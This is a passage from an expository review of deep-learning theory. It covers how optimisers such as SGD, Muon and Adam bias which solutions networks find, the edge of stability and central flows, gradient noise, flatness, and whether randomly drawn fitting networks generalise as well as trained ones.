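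SGD learned a shared layer of rank about 4, the smallest rank that can solve the task, and gave correct answers on combinations that were not in the training data. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on most of the others.

The result was similar with full Muon and a two-layer transformer. The network learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but it did poorly on −2 when trained with Muon.

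Presenting the training data in a graded order did not help Muon, but making it learn the weights in sequence did. This supports the explanation that one-by-one learning matters, and it is stronger evidence than comparing two optimisers, which differ in many ways. However, all these tasks are small and artificial. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD, because the training becomes unstable, so the comparison at that scale, which would matter most in practice, cannot yet be made.

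### What the theorems leave out

Few of these results apply to a deep nonlinear network after a realistic amount of training. The margin theorems cover deep networks, but only in the limit of infinite training time. The results on matrix factorisation describe the whole course of training for linear networks only. Dragutinović and colleagues extend the one-by-one account to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. They show that gradient flow trains one attention unit at a time, while a simplified version of Muon trains all of them together. They prove this only for a single layer of linear attention whose starting weights are already aligned with the structure of the data.

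In nonlinear regression, it is hard to describe exactly which solutions gradient flow favours, even for very small models. Vardi discusses a network made of a single ReLU. If gradient flow from zero always reached the fitting solution that minimised some complexity function of the weights, that function would have to give the same value to all non-zero weights, so it could not distinguish between solutions. However, the norm of the solution that gradient flow finds is at most twice the smallest norm of any fitting solution. The bias towards low-rank weight matrices does not reliably carry over to nonlinear regression either, since gradient flow has no such general bias in two-layer ReLU networks trained on small data sets with squared error.

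Despite these failures, a more complicated measure of simplicity might still work. In 2020, Assaf Dauber and colleagues challenged this idea using convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys and theorists can already prove that SGD predicts well. They constructed cases in which no implicit regulariser (a fixed measure that SGD minimises among the solutions that fit the data) can explain SGD's success. These cases show that an algorithm can generalise without selecting the simplest solution by any such measure. They don't involve neural networks, so an implicit regulariser could still explain generalisation there.

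Since 2020, most progress has come from following the path training takes instead of looking for one quantity that training minimises. Examples include the theorems on residual networks and on attention, and the comparison of SGD with Muon. Nearly all of this work still assumes infinitely small steps and no batch noise, but the larger steps and the noise of ordinary training can also bias which solution it finds.

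## What step size and gradient noise add

To separate the effects of finite steps and batch noise, researchers study full-batch gradient descent, which takes finite steps but computes each one from the whole training set, so only the starting weights are random. Finite steps alone steer training towards flatter solutions, and batch noise adds to the effect. It is much less clear that flatness is why trained networks predict well.

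### A hidden penalty on steep slopes

One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the start of the step. Gradient flow, run for the same length of time η, keeps adjusting its direction as the slope changes, so it moves by approximately

−η∇L + (η²/2)·H∇L

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The finite step therefore differs from the flow by −(η²/2)·H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this difference is a small extra move towards places where the slope is gentler. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, concluded that gradient descent closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

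L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖²

The error per step shrinks as η³ for this flow, compared with η² for the flow on L itself. The second term penalises steep slopes, although it is not part of L. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty shows up only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow over the same elapsed time, because a full-batch step is by definition exactly −η∇L. The penalty vanishes wherever the slope is zero, so every solution with zero loss remains a solution. But it changes the path that training takes, and in an overparameterised network a different path can end at a different solution.

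The product model from earlier, with output w₁w₂ and target 1, shows this exactly. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. If e is the current error, w₁w₂ − 1, then a finite step multiplies that quantity by

1 − η²e²

Each step makes the two weights slightly more equal in size, and the modified loss predicts that this imbalance shrinks at the same rate when η is small. At a solution the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when the weights are equal in size, so finite steps lead to flatter solutions. From (3, 0), gradient flow ends at about (3.02, 0.33), with a sharpness of 9.22, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends at a sharpness of 9.13. The effect is small because the error soon reaches zero and the imbalance stops shrinking.

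Barrett and Dherin tested the idea on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5 and layers of 50 to 1,600 units. When test accuracy peaked, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher accuracy. They also lost less accuracy when random noise was added to their weights. But the step size changes many things at once, so the experiment that added the penalty explicitly to the loss is better evidence. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, by more than 12% on CIFAR10. The run without the penalty must therefore have scored below 90%, which is low for such a network.

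The penalty is specific to plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats the derivation for Adam and RMSprop and finds a term that involves the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the sum of their squares. This term usually makes that sum harder to reduce, but it can instead penalise the sum, depending on the settings and the stage of training.

### The edge of stability

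The derivation assumes small steps, but the steps used in practice are often too large for that assumption to hold. For a bowl-shaped loss ½Sx² with curvature S, each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so x jumps from side to side of the minimum but gets closer to it. A step size of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, so x moves away from the minimum without limit. The boundary between convergence and divergence is S = 2/η.

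Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch training. It kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining run, although one would expect successful training to stay below it. They call the rise progressive sharpening and the later regime the edge of stability. At the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks, a small transformer, and two common losses.

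Avoiding this regime would make training much slower. They trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR10 with a close numerical approximation of gradient flow. Its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps it took at a step size of 0.16. At 0.16, the threshold 2/η is 12.5, less than a hundredth of that peak.

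In another experiment, a small network trained at a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at about 200. When the step size was then cut to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. The step size thus sets a ceiling on sharpness, and the network reaches it because moving downhill keeps leading to sharper places, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

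### Why training does not diverge

The bowl-shaped approximation predicts that the weights should fly apart once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Alex Damian and colleagues found the missing piece in 2023, in the next term of the approximation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their recent average, along the direction u in which the loss curves most. The gradient there is approximately

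∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

where ∇L, S and ∇S are taken at the average position. The middle term produces the oscillation. It changes sign as the weights jump from one side to the other, so it averages out. The last term contains x², which is positive on both sides, so it doesn't average out. Its effect is a step downhill on the sharpness itself, and larger oscillations make this step larger. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillations grow until they push it back below 2/η, and then they die down.

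The product model shows the correction at work. With η = 0.25 the ceiling is 8, so gradient descent cannot settle at the gradient-flow solution, whose sharpness is 9.22. Starting again from (3, 0):

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 8.44 |
| 2 | 2.77 | −0.19 | 1.15 | 7.61 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 6.52 |
| 4 | 2.41 | −0.03 | 0.57 | 5.80 |
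| 5 | 2.40 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 5.39 |
| End | 2.34 | 0.43 | 0 | 5.29 |

The loss more than doubles before it falls. The large errors during these jumps shrink w₁² − w₂² quickly, and training ends at a sharpness of 5.65. A step size 2.5 times as large thus lowers the final sharpness by 3.57 instead of 0.09.

This model ends well below the ceiling, whereas real networks stay close to it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple models such as matrix factorisation often show this gap. They constructed another simple function on which training ends just below 2/η, and proved why.

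### Central flows

Following each oscillation is hard, especially when the weights oscillate in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead describe the smoothed path. With one oscillating direction, they replace x² by its average σ² and get

dw/dt = −η·[∇L + ½σ²·∇S]

They then fix σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. Only one value makes the downward push from the oscillations cancel the upward push from progressive sharpening:

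σ² = 2·⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which here measures how much the downhill direction on the loss points towards greater sharpness. The resulting path, the central flow, is gradient flow without the component that would raise the sharpness above the ceiling. When the sharpness is below the ceiling, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

They tested this on a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, trained on part of CIFAR10 with a step size of 0.01. After the sharpness reached its ceiling of 200 at around step 2,900, the central flow stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The formula for σ² also predicted the size of the oscillations. In the same study, Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was only slightly more accurate than gradient flow below the ceiling, and it failed at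 the ceiling, where most of the departure from gradient flow occurs. For full-batch training at practical step sizes, the ceiling on sharpness therefore matters more than the penalty on slopes.

The derivation of the central flow was informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime in which the flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. Other models keep some of the detail that the central flow averages away. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives a two-weight loss on which gradient descent and the central flow take different paths. Gradient descent bounces until the sharpness is low enough, while the central flow moves along the boundary of the stable region.

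With small batches, the full-batch sharpness no longer settles at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness does instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It is generally larger than full-batch sharpness, so when it settles at 2/η, full-batch sharpness stays below that value. This fits the earlier observation that small batches lead to flatter solutions. Two later papers, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), offer derivations of the gap.

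### Noise as temperature

An older account of small batches focuses on their randomness. The gradient of a random batch of B examples is the full gradient plus a sampling error with variance proportional to 1/B. A step of size η turns this error into a random move with variance proportional to η²/B. One unit of training time contains 1/η steps, so the variance per unit of time is proportional to η/B. Physicists use a stochastic differential equation to describe a particle that slides downhill under random kicks. A temperature sets the strength of the kicks. When the same equation is used to model SGD, the temperature is η/B, so doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

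Smith and Le (2017) used the model in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* to predict the best batch size. They reasoned that test accuracy should peak at an intermediate amount of noise, because the gradient moves the parameters towards deep minima while the noise moves them towards broad ones. Their noise scale is ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples, because they define the loss as a sum over examples instead of an average. If the best noise scale is fixed, the best batch size is proportional to both η and N.

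Smith and Le trained a network with one layer of 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images. With a step size of 1, the network failed to train on batches smaller than about 10, and batches of 30 gave better test accuracy than the full set of 1,000. When they varied the step size over two orders of magnitude, the best batch size changed in proportion. It was also proportional to training set size, but only above about 20,000 images. These results support the scaling rule. But the advantage of small batches shrank considerably when they added an ordinary penalty on large weights, so noise is not the only way to get most of the benefit.

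The scaling rule also doesn't show that the randomness itself is what helps. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, who share their first author with the earlier paper, argued that it isn't. Practitioners normally shuffle the training set and go through it once per epoch, so every example is used exactly once. For small steps, the sampling errors then nearly cancel by the end of each epoch. What remains is a systematic effect like Barrett and Dherin's. Averaged over the order of the batches, SGD follows gradient flow on

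L + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_batch‖² over the batches)

This penalty equals the full-batch penalty plus η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients. That variance is proportional to 1/B, so for small batches the penalty depends mainly on η/B, as the temperature does. To tell the two explanations apart, Smith and colleagues took n consecutive steps on each batch, each with 1/n of the usual step size. This leaves the temperature the same but divides the penalty by n.

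With the step size tuned separately for each n, a wide residual network reached 93.5% test accuracy on CIFAR10 with ordinary SGD and 88.8% with n = 16, even though the n = 16 version made 16 times as many updates. If temperature governed the result, the two accuracies should have been about equal.

Adding the penalty explicitly gave a similar answer. At a small step size of 2⁻⁹, the best penalty strength was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best step size for ordinary SGD. This agreement is striking because the theory assumes ηN/B is small and so should barely apply here, where ηN/B is about 24 (50,000 images, batches of 32 and a step size of 2⁻⁶). Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and they leave open whether the oscillations near instability also contribute.

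### Drift among solutions that fit

Both penalties disappear once the network fits its data exactly. With squared error, the gradient for one example is its error times the gradient of the network's output. When every error is zero, every batch has zero gradient, and SGD stops moving even with small batches. Guy Blanc and colleagues, and later Damian and colleagues, studied SGD with a little fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. The network cannot memorise this noise as it could permanently wrong labels, so the errors never vanish and the weights keep moving.

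In the product model, w₁² − w₂² still shrinks by the factor 1 − η²e² at each step, but label noise now keeps the average of e² at or above the noise variance. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the difference halves about every 27,000 steps. The weights drift along the curve of solutions until they fluctuate around (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2, the lowest value on the curve.

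All solutions of that model compute the same function, so this drift cannot affect its predictions. The drift can affect predictions in the model with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², again trained only on the input (1, 2) with target 5. At the flattest setting of u and v for each solution, the sharpness is 36 for w = (1, 2), 40 for w = (0, 2.5) and 20 for w = (5, 0), the flattest of all. Label noise therefore moves the weights towards (5, 0), whether training first reached (1, 2) or (0, 2.5).

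This happens because the second input is larger, so noise changes u₂ by twice the percentage that it changes u₁. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a number at 99% of its old value, while 20% each way leaves it at 96%. Training then raises both numbers until the model fits the data again, leaving u₁ higher than before and u₂ lower. On the new input (1, 0), the prediction changes from 1 or 0 to 5.

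Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora proved a general version of this drift. As Larsson (2026) describes in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, their result requires that the solutions form a smooth surface and that the loss curve upwards in every direction away from it. As the step size goes to zero and training time grows to match, SGD then behaves like a random process on the surface, biased towards places where the loss curves less. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that existing results of this kind hold only in such limits and only when the loss is already near zero.

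The smooth-surface condition excludes the crossings and corners that singular learning theory is about. Larsson allows them but assumes Langevin dynamics, with noise of equal strength in all directions. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the x-axis away from the origin, and 1/4 on the y-axis. If the weights start on the x-axis, noise keeps pushing them a little way up the walls of the valley. The valley is wider near the origin, so the slope of the walls also pushes them along the axis towards the origin, with an average pull of 2/x. They reach the origin, move onto the y-axis and stay there. Larsson derives this kind of behaviour for general analytic losses, with the weights always moving towards more degenerate solutions.

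Larsson identifies the limiting motion within each type of solution but does not prove that the whole process converges to it. His methods also do not immediately extend to real batch noise, which is much stronger in some directions than in others. The result concerns the direction of drift, so it does not show whether ordinary SGD ends up distributed like a Bayesian posterior.

### From flatness to good predictions

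In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that, at a fixed step size, test accuracy usually falls as batches get larger, and that training with small batches ends in flatter minima. An intuitive explanation is that flatter minima generalize better because the loss on new data is similar to the training loss but slightly shifted. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 at a solution with curvature 2 and by 0.5 at one with curvature 100.

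Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can turn a flat solution into a sharp one without changing any predictions, as with (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the product model. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

Smith and Le respond to this with a Bayesian argument. They judge a solution by the evidence, the total probability that the model gives to the training labels. In a Gaussian approximation, each direction lowers the logarithm of the evidence by ½ log(h/p), where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction and p is the strength of the prior's pull towards zero. Measuring a weight in units a tenth as large multiplies its value by 10 and divides both h and p by 100, so their ratio doesn't change. In a logistic regression on 800 images of the digits 0 and 1, the evidence was highest at the same regularisation strength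 that gave the lowest test loss.

This reply supports a version of flatness that takes the prior into account, but not sharpness as researchers usually report it. The bell-curve approximation also breaks down for neural networks because they are singular models, for which the learning coefficient is a finer measure. Smith and Le could not compute the Bayesian evidence for deep networks.

Sharpness can also fall because the network becomes more certain of answers it already gives, which has little to do with simplicity. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training. The second derivative of this loss with respect to the network's score is small when the network is confident. For two classes, it is about 0.1 when the score is 2 and about 0.00005 when the score is 10.

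Even when flatness changes the function, it may not improve it. In the model with u and v, the flattest solution uses only the first input, which is right if the true relation is (5, 0) but wrong if it is (0, 2.5). The preference also depends on units of measurement. If the second input were recorded as 0.5 instead of 2, the flattest solution would use only that input.

In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison of several definitions of sharpness, including some designed to be unaffected by rescaling, on modern image and language networks. Sharpness correlated only weakly with generalisation and more strongly with training settings such as the step size. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set.

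The edge of stability helps explain such a pattern, because the step size sets the ceiling on sharpness and also changes the route through weight space, the amount of noise and how far training gets. If larger step sizes happen to generalise better, sharpness and test error will fall together whether or not one causes the other. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. The explicit penalties of Barrett and Dherin and of Smith and colleagues are better evidence, since they change the training objective directly. But they penalise gradients along the whole route, so they do not show that the benefit comes from a flat end point.

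### Training without noise

In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained modern image networks on CIFAR10 using full batches, which removes batch noise. They matched the accuracy of SGD after adding explicit regularisation that included a penalty on gradients. Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. The result does not show that the networks would have generalised as well without any of these biases, because the regularisation replaced an implicit preference with an explicit one. It is consistent with the view of Smith and colleagues that the useful part of batch noise is its systematic effect.

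All these experiments go through the same training set many times. Language models are often trained on each example only once during pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text, and this changes the effect of gradient noise. When every batch is new, there is no fixed training set to memorise, and each batch's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the expected loss on new data. The network also never reaches a set of zero-loss solutions along which the noise could make it drift.

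Nikhil Vyas and colleagues tested this case in 2023 on image and language data and found that small batches didn't improve generalisation when each example was used only once. Their only benefit was that a noisy step takes less computation than an accurate one. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists as an open question whether batch noise is "essential for exploration or mere computational convenience". For single-pass training, the evidence from Vyas and colleagues favours convenience. Their finding is about batch size, though, and the upper limit that a finite step size places on sharpness doesn't depend on noise.

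## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

The million-run comparison of SGD with random draws approximated the real posterior with a Gaussian process, which left out feature learning. Guess and check avoids this approximation by drawing random weights for an ordinary network until a draw classifies every training example correctly. The result is an exact sample from the fit-or-fail posterior. Comparing these networks with trained ones of the same design is the most direct test of whether good predictions come from the architecture or the optimiser.

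### The cost of guessing

Guess and check needs an average of 1/P(S) draws to find a network that fits the training set, where P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits it. If a random network labelled n two-class examples by tossing a fair coin for each, P(S) would be 1/2^n, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With 64 examples, a computer testing a million networks a second would take about 580,000 years on average to find one that fits.

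A preference for simple functions reduces the number of draws needed to find a network that fits the data, but that number still grows exponentially as long as each new example rules out a fixed share of the networks that fit so far. If each example rules out only 10% of them, 100 more examples multiply the number of draws by about 38,000. For 10,000 MNIST images, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate P(S) at roughly e^−1,400, which implies about 10^608 draws. Experiments with guess and check therefore use two classes and at most a few dozen training images.

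### A comparison at equal loss

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran the first well-known comparison of randomly drawn and trained networks. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fit the training images. The network could fit these images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so a good fit did not guarantee good generalisation.

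Random networks that fitted the data generalised much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this, which says that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that don't.

However, they compared SGD with guess and check only among networks with similar loss. Larger weights can lower a ReLU network's loss without changing its answers, so they rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss. All the networks fitted the training set perfectly, but those in the lower-loss bins predicted better. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for a talk that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that guess and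 check finds have a higher loss.

The binned comparison tests whether random networks predict as well as trained ones that fit the data by a similar margin. They can do so even if SGD reaches large margins far more often, which is the kind of bias that the margin theorems describe. Plain guess and check uses a fit-or-fail likelihood. Replacing it with one based on the loss would give a different posterior, but could justify the bins because that posterior would also favour networks with larger margins.

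For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods that need no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient ones, and all of them did far better than a linear model. These results are evidence that good generalisation doesn't require anything specific to SGD. They are weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis, a caveat also included in the slides, because when a search improves one network step by step, its starting point and path could influence where it ends.

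### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the close match to the way Chiang and colleagues had started SGD. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s.

| Starting weights | SGD, test accuracy | Guess and check, test accuracy |
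|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Standard scale | 96.3% | about the same as above |

The standard scale for initial weights, called Kaiming initialisation, is smaller when a unit has more inputs. With it, SGD's error fell from 16.4% to 3.7%. Guess and check didn't improve, because changing the scale of a layer's weights doesn't change this network's answers.

SGD is sensitive to the scale of the weights because large weights stop training early. In a five-layer network, making the weights in every layer five times as large makes the scores 3,125 times as large. A correctly classified example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so with large weights SGD practically stops as soon as it fits the data, while some training images are still close to the boundary.

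Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already classified all 16 images correctly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as networks trained from an ordinary start. In this task, networks with around 96% accuracy therefore fill only a small part of the space of weights that fit the data, and SGD reliably moves into that part.

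This is strong evidence against treating SGD as a sampler from the fit-or-fail posterior. The posterior over functions is the same at both starting scales, but SGD's results differ greatly, so SGD cannot match the posterior at both. The gap may be narrower on larger tasks. Many more functions fit sixteen images than fit the 10,000 that Mingard and colleagues used, and they found almost equal errors for SGD and the posterior on MNIST. Even with sixteen images, the architecture accounts for most of the accuracy, since a function chosen at random from all those that fit would score about 50%.

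### Two ways to normalise the loss

The effect of widening the network depends on the choice of normalisation. Chiang and colleagues divided the score by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Peleg and Hein object that this penalises wide layers. For example, a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 2 if it has 4 units, and 10 if it has 100. With three such layers, the normalised score is 125 times smaller in the wider network, although the two networks can compute the same function.

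A bin with a fixed normalised loss therefore selects for larger real margins as the network gets wider. This could explain why random networks in the same bin seemed to improve with width.

Peleg and Hein instead divide the score by an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which the score changes with the input. A score of 6 with a Lipschitz constant of 2 means the input is at least 3 units from the boundary. With this normalisation, the accuracy of random networks in a fixed bin fell as the networks got wider, instead of rising.

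Their measure also has a weakness, because the Lipschitz constant of a whole network is hard to compute and they use the steepest slope at any training or test image instead. The true constant may be larger, in which case the normalised score overstates the guaranteed distance. They therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, without bins. Well-initialised SGD also reaches such low normalised losses that its networks share almost no bins with the random ones. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, the losses did overlap, and the SGD networks were still more accurate than random ones in the same bin.

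### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network: LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. They used pairs of classes from MNIST, with up to 32 training images, and from CIFAR10, with up to 24. The architecture is probably the cause if a change in size affects randomly drawn and SGD-trained networks alike, but training must be involved if it affects only the SGD-trained ones.

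Width mainly affected networks trained with SGD. Their accuracy rose and their margins grew substantially as the layers got wider. For random networks, accuracy and the fraction of draws that fitted the data stayed about the same, apart from a slight early gain in accuracy for LeNet on CIFAR10. The narrowest network could also generalise well after training on 400 images, so good weight settings existed at that width too, but SGD didn't find them with less data.

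Random networks became less accurate with every added layer, while networks trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same. As depth increased, fewer random draws fitted the data and margins shrank. SGD could compensate for the extra depth on an easy pair such as 0 and 7, but its accuracy also fell on harder pairs. Peleg and Hein attribute the drop in accuracy to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they suspect that with enough data it would help random networks too, but guess and check cannot test this.

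### When theory guarantees that random networks generalise

Theorems can cover training sets far too large for guess and check. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, suppose that some small network, the teacher, produced the labels. A larger network, the student, gets random weights until it fits the training data. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen student has an error below ε if the number of examples is at least

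[log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

Guess and check stops, at the latest, when it draws the teacher's function, which takes about 1/p draws, so it chooses from a list of roughly 1/p functions that doesn't depend on the data. A function with error ε or more fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Once N is well above log(1/p)/ε, any such function on the list is unlikely to fit. This proof is close to the PAC-Bayes argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues, but it guarantees low error for nearly every network that guess and check returns, whereas the usual PAC-Bayes bound covers their average error.

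The remaining step is to show that p isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues draw each weight uniformly from Q values, including zero. A student with one hidden layer and no constant offsets computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have zero outgoing weights. The incoming weights of the rest can then take any of the Q values, so an enormous number of weight settings give the teacher's function.

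Suppose there are 100 inputs, a teacher with 5 hidden units, a student with 1,000, and 16 possible values per weight. The student matches the teacher if 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights have the right values, so p is at least 16^(−1,500). About 42,000 examples are then enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound based on all of the student's 101,000 weights would require about 2.8 million.

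The student's width still matters, since every extra hidden unit adds an outgoing weight that must be zero. Extra width matters more in deeper networks, because an unused unit connects to many units in the next layer and all of those weights must be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this effect by giving each unit an adjustable scale factor, so that a single zero switches the whole unit off. Practical networks often have similar factors.

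The theorem is useful only if a narrow teacher exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, to explain a 30% error on ImageNet, the teacher would need about an eighth of ResNet-18's channels per layer and roughly 241,000 two-bit weights, or 60 kilobytes in total. It would also have to label every ImageNet picture correctly. They point out that nobody can check whether such a teacher exists, because training may fail to find it even if it does. An extension allows the teacher to make some errors, but the bound then requires more data.

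### When the error is exactly zero

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a stronger conclusion under stricter conditions. If the outputs are exact numbers without noise, a random exact fit has zero error on new data once the number of examples reaches

(dimension of weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

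The correct weights are those that reproduce the true function on every input. Each new example adds an equation, which normally lowers the dimension of the set of wrong weights that still fit the data by one, while the set of correct weights stays the same. Eventually the wrong set has a lower dimension than the correct one, and a random draw from all the weights that fit the data has probability zero of landing in it, as a random point in a room has no chance of lying exactly on a given sheet of paper.

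A model with three weights shows this. Let the output be w₁(w₂x₁ + w₃x₂), and let the true output always be zero. The settings with w₁ = 0 are all correct and form a plane, so the formula gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 examples. The weights that fit the single example (1, 2) form two planes, w₁ = 0 and w₂ + 2w₃ = 0. Nearly all the weights in the second plane give wrong outputs on other inputs, so a random draw may fail there. Adding the example (1, 1) leaves only the plane w₁ = 0 and the line w₂ = w₃ = 0, and both give the right output for every input.

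For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, the same sizes as before and constant offsets, the threshold is 1,507 examples, although the student has about 102,000 weights. This threshold still rises with the student's width. For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues obtain a threshold that depends only on the teacher's size. But we can learn little from this result about random draws in particular, because 101 examples in general position already determine a linear function of 100 inputs with an offset. The threshold is always higher than 101, so once the number of examples reaches it, every solution that fits them is correct, regardless of the method used to find it.

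The theorem requires analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a student that can represent the true function exactly. It also requires each label to be an exact real number. A class label only restricts the score to one side of a boundary, so it reduces the volume of the set of fitting weights but not its dimension. In regression, guess and check never finds an exact fit. Yoshida and colleagues also prove that the error is small for weights drawn within a small distance of an exact fit, but guess and check accepts weights by their loss, not by that distance.

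Their experiment with LeNet on MNIST is only loosely connected to the theorem. Guess and check was too slow, so they used Adam to produce the "random" networks, which assumes the optimiser adds little bias. They report broadly similar results with a gradient-free search.

### When random networks do no better than chance

Random draws provably fail in matrix factorisation, where gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions. Alexander and colleagues consider the recovery of a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. They test each solution on measurements that have no overlap with the training ones. As the layers get wider, the probability that a fitting draw does well on this test approaches the probability for a draw that ignores the training data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between these probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1 over the square root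 of the width.

The earlier two-by-two matrix, with 1 and 3 in the top row and 3 at the lower left, shows why. With a single hidden unit, the product of the two factors has rank one, so any draw that fits the known entries must have 9 in the missing place. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many small random products, so by the central limit theorem the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The three known entries then give no information about the fourth, which in a fitting draw is a random number centred on zero.

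Gradient descent does not have this problem. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for linear networks with two layers, which shows that gradient descent from very small random weights recovers the matrix with high probability if the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices well enough. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

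The experiments used five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. As predicted, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent did well at every width. The width theorem covers tanh units but not leaky ReLUs. The same pattern appeared with both, although gradient descent was less accurate with leaky ReLUs.

One gap in the theorem is that it keeps the limit on the training loss fixed as the width grows. A stricter limit chosen for each width might restore good generalisation. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only under much stronger assumptions.

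Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product has norm one, the paper proves that the probability of a bad draw falls at least as fast as 1 over the depth. Multiplying many random matrices together makes the product nearly rank one, because small differences in how much they stretch each direction compound. If each factor stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, 20 factors would stretch it about 3,300 times as much. When the true matrix also has rank one, almost any deep random product that fits the measurements must be close to the true matrix.

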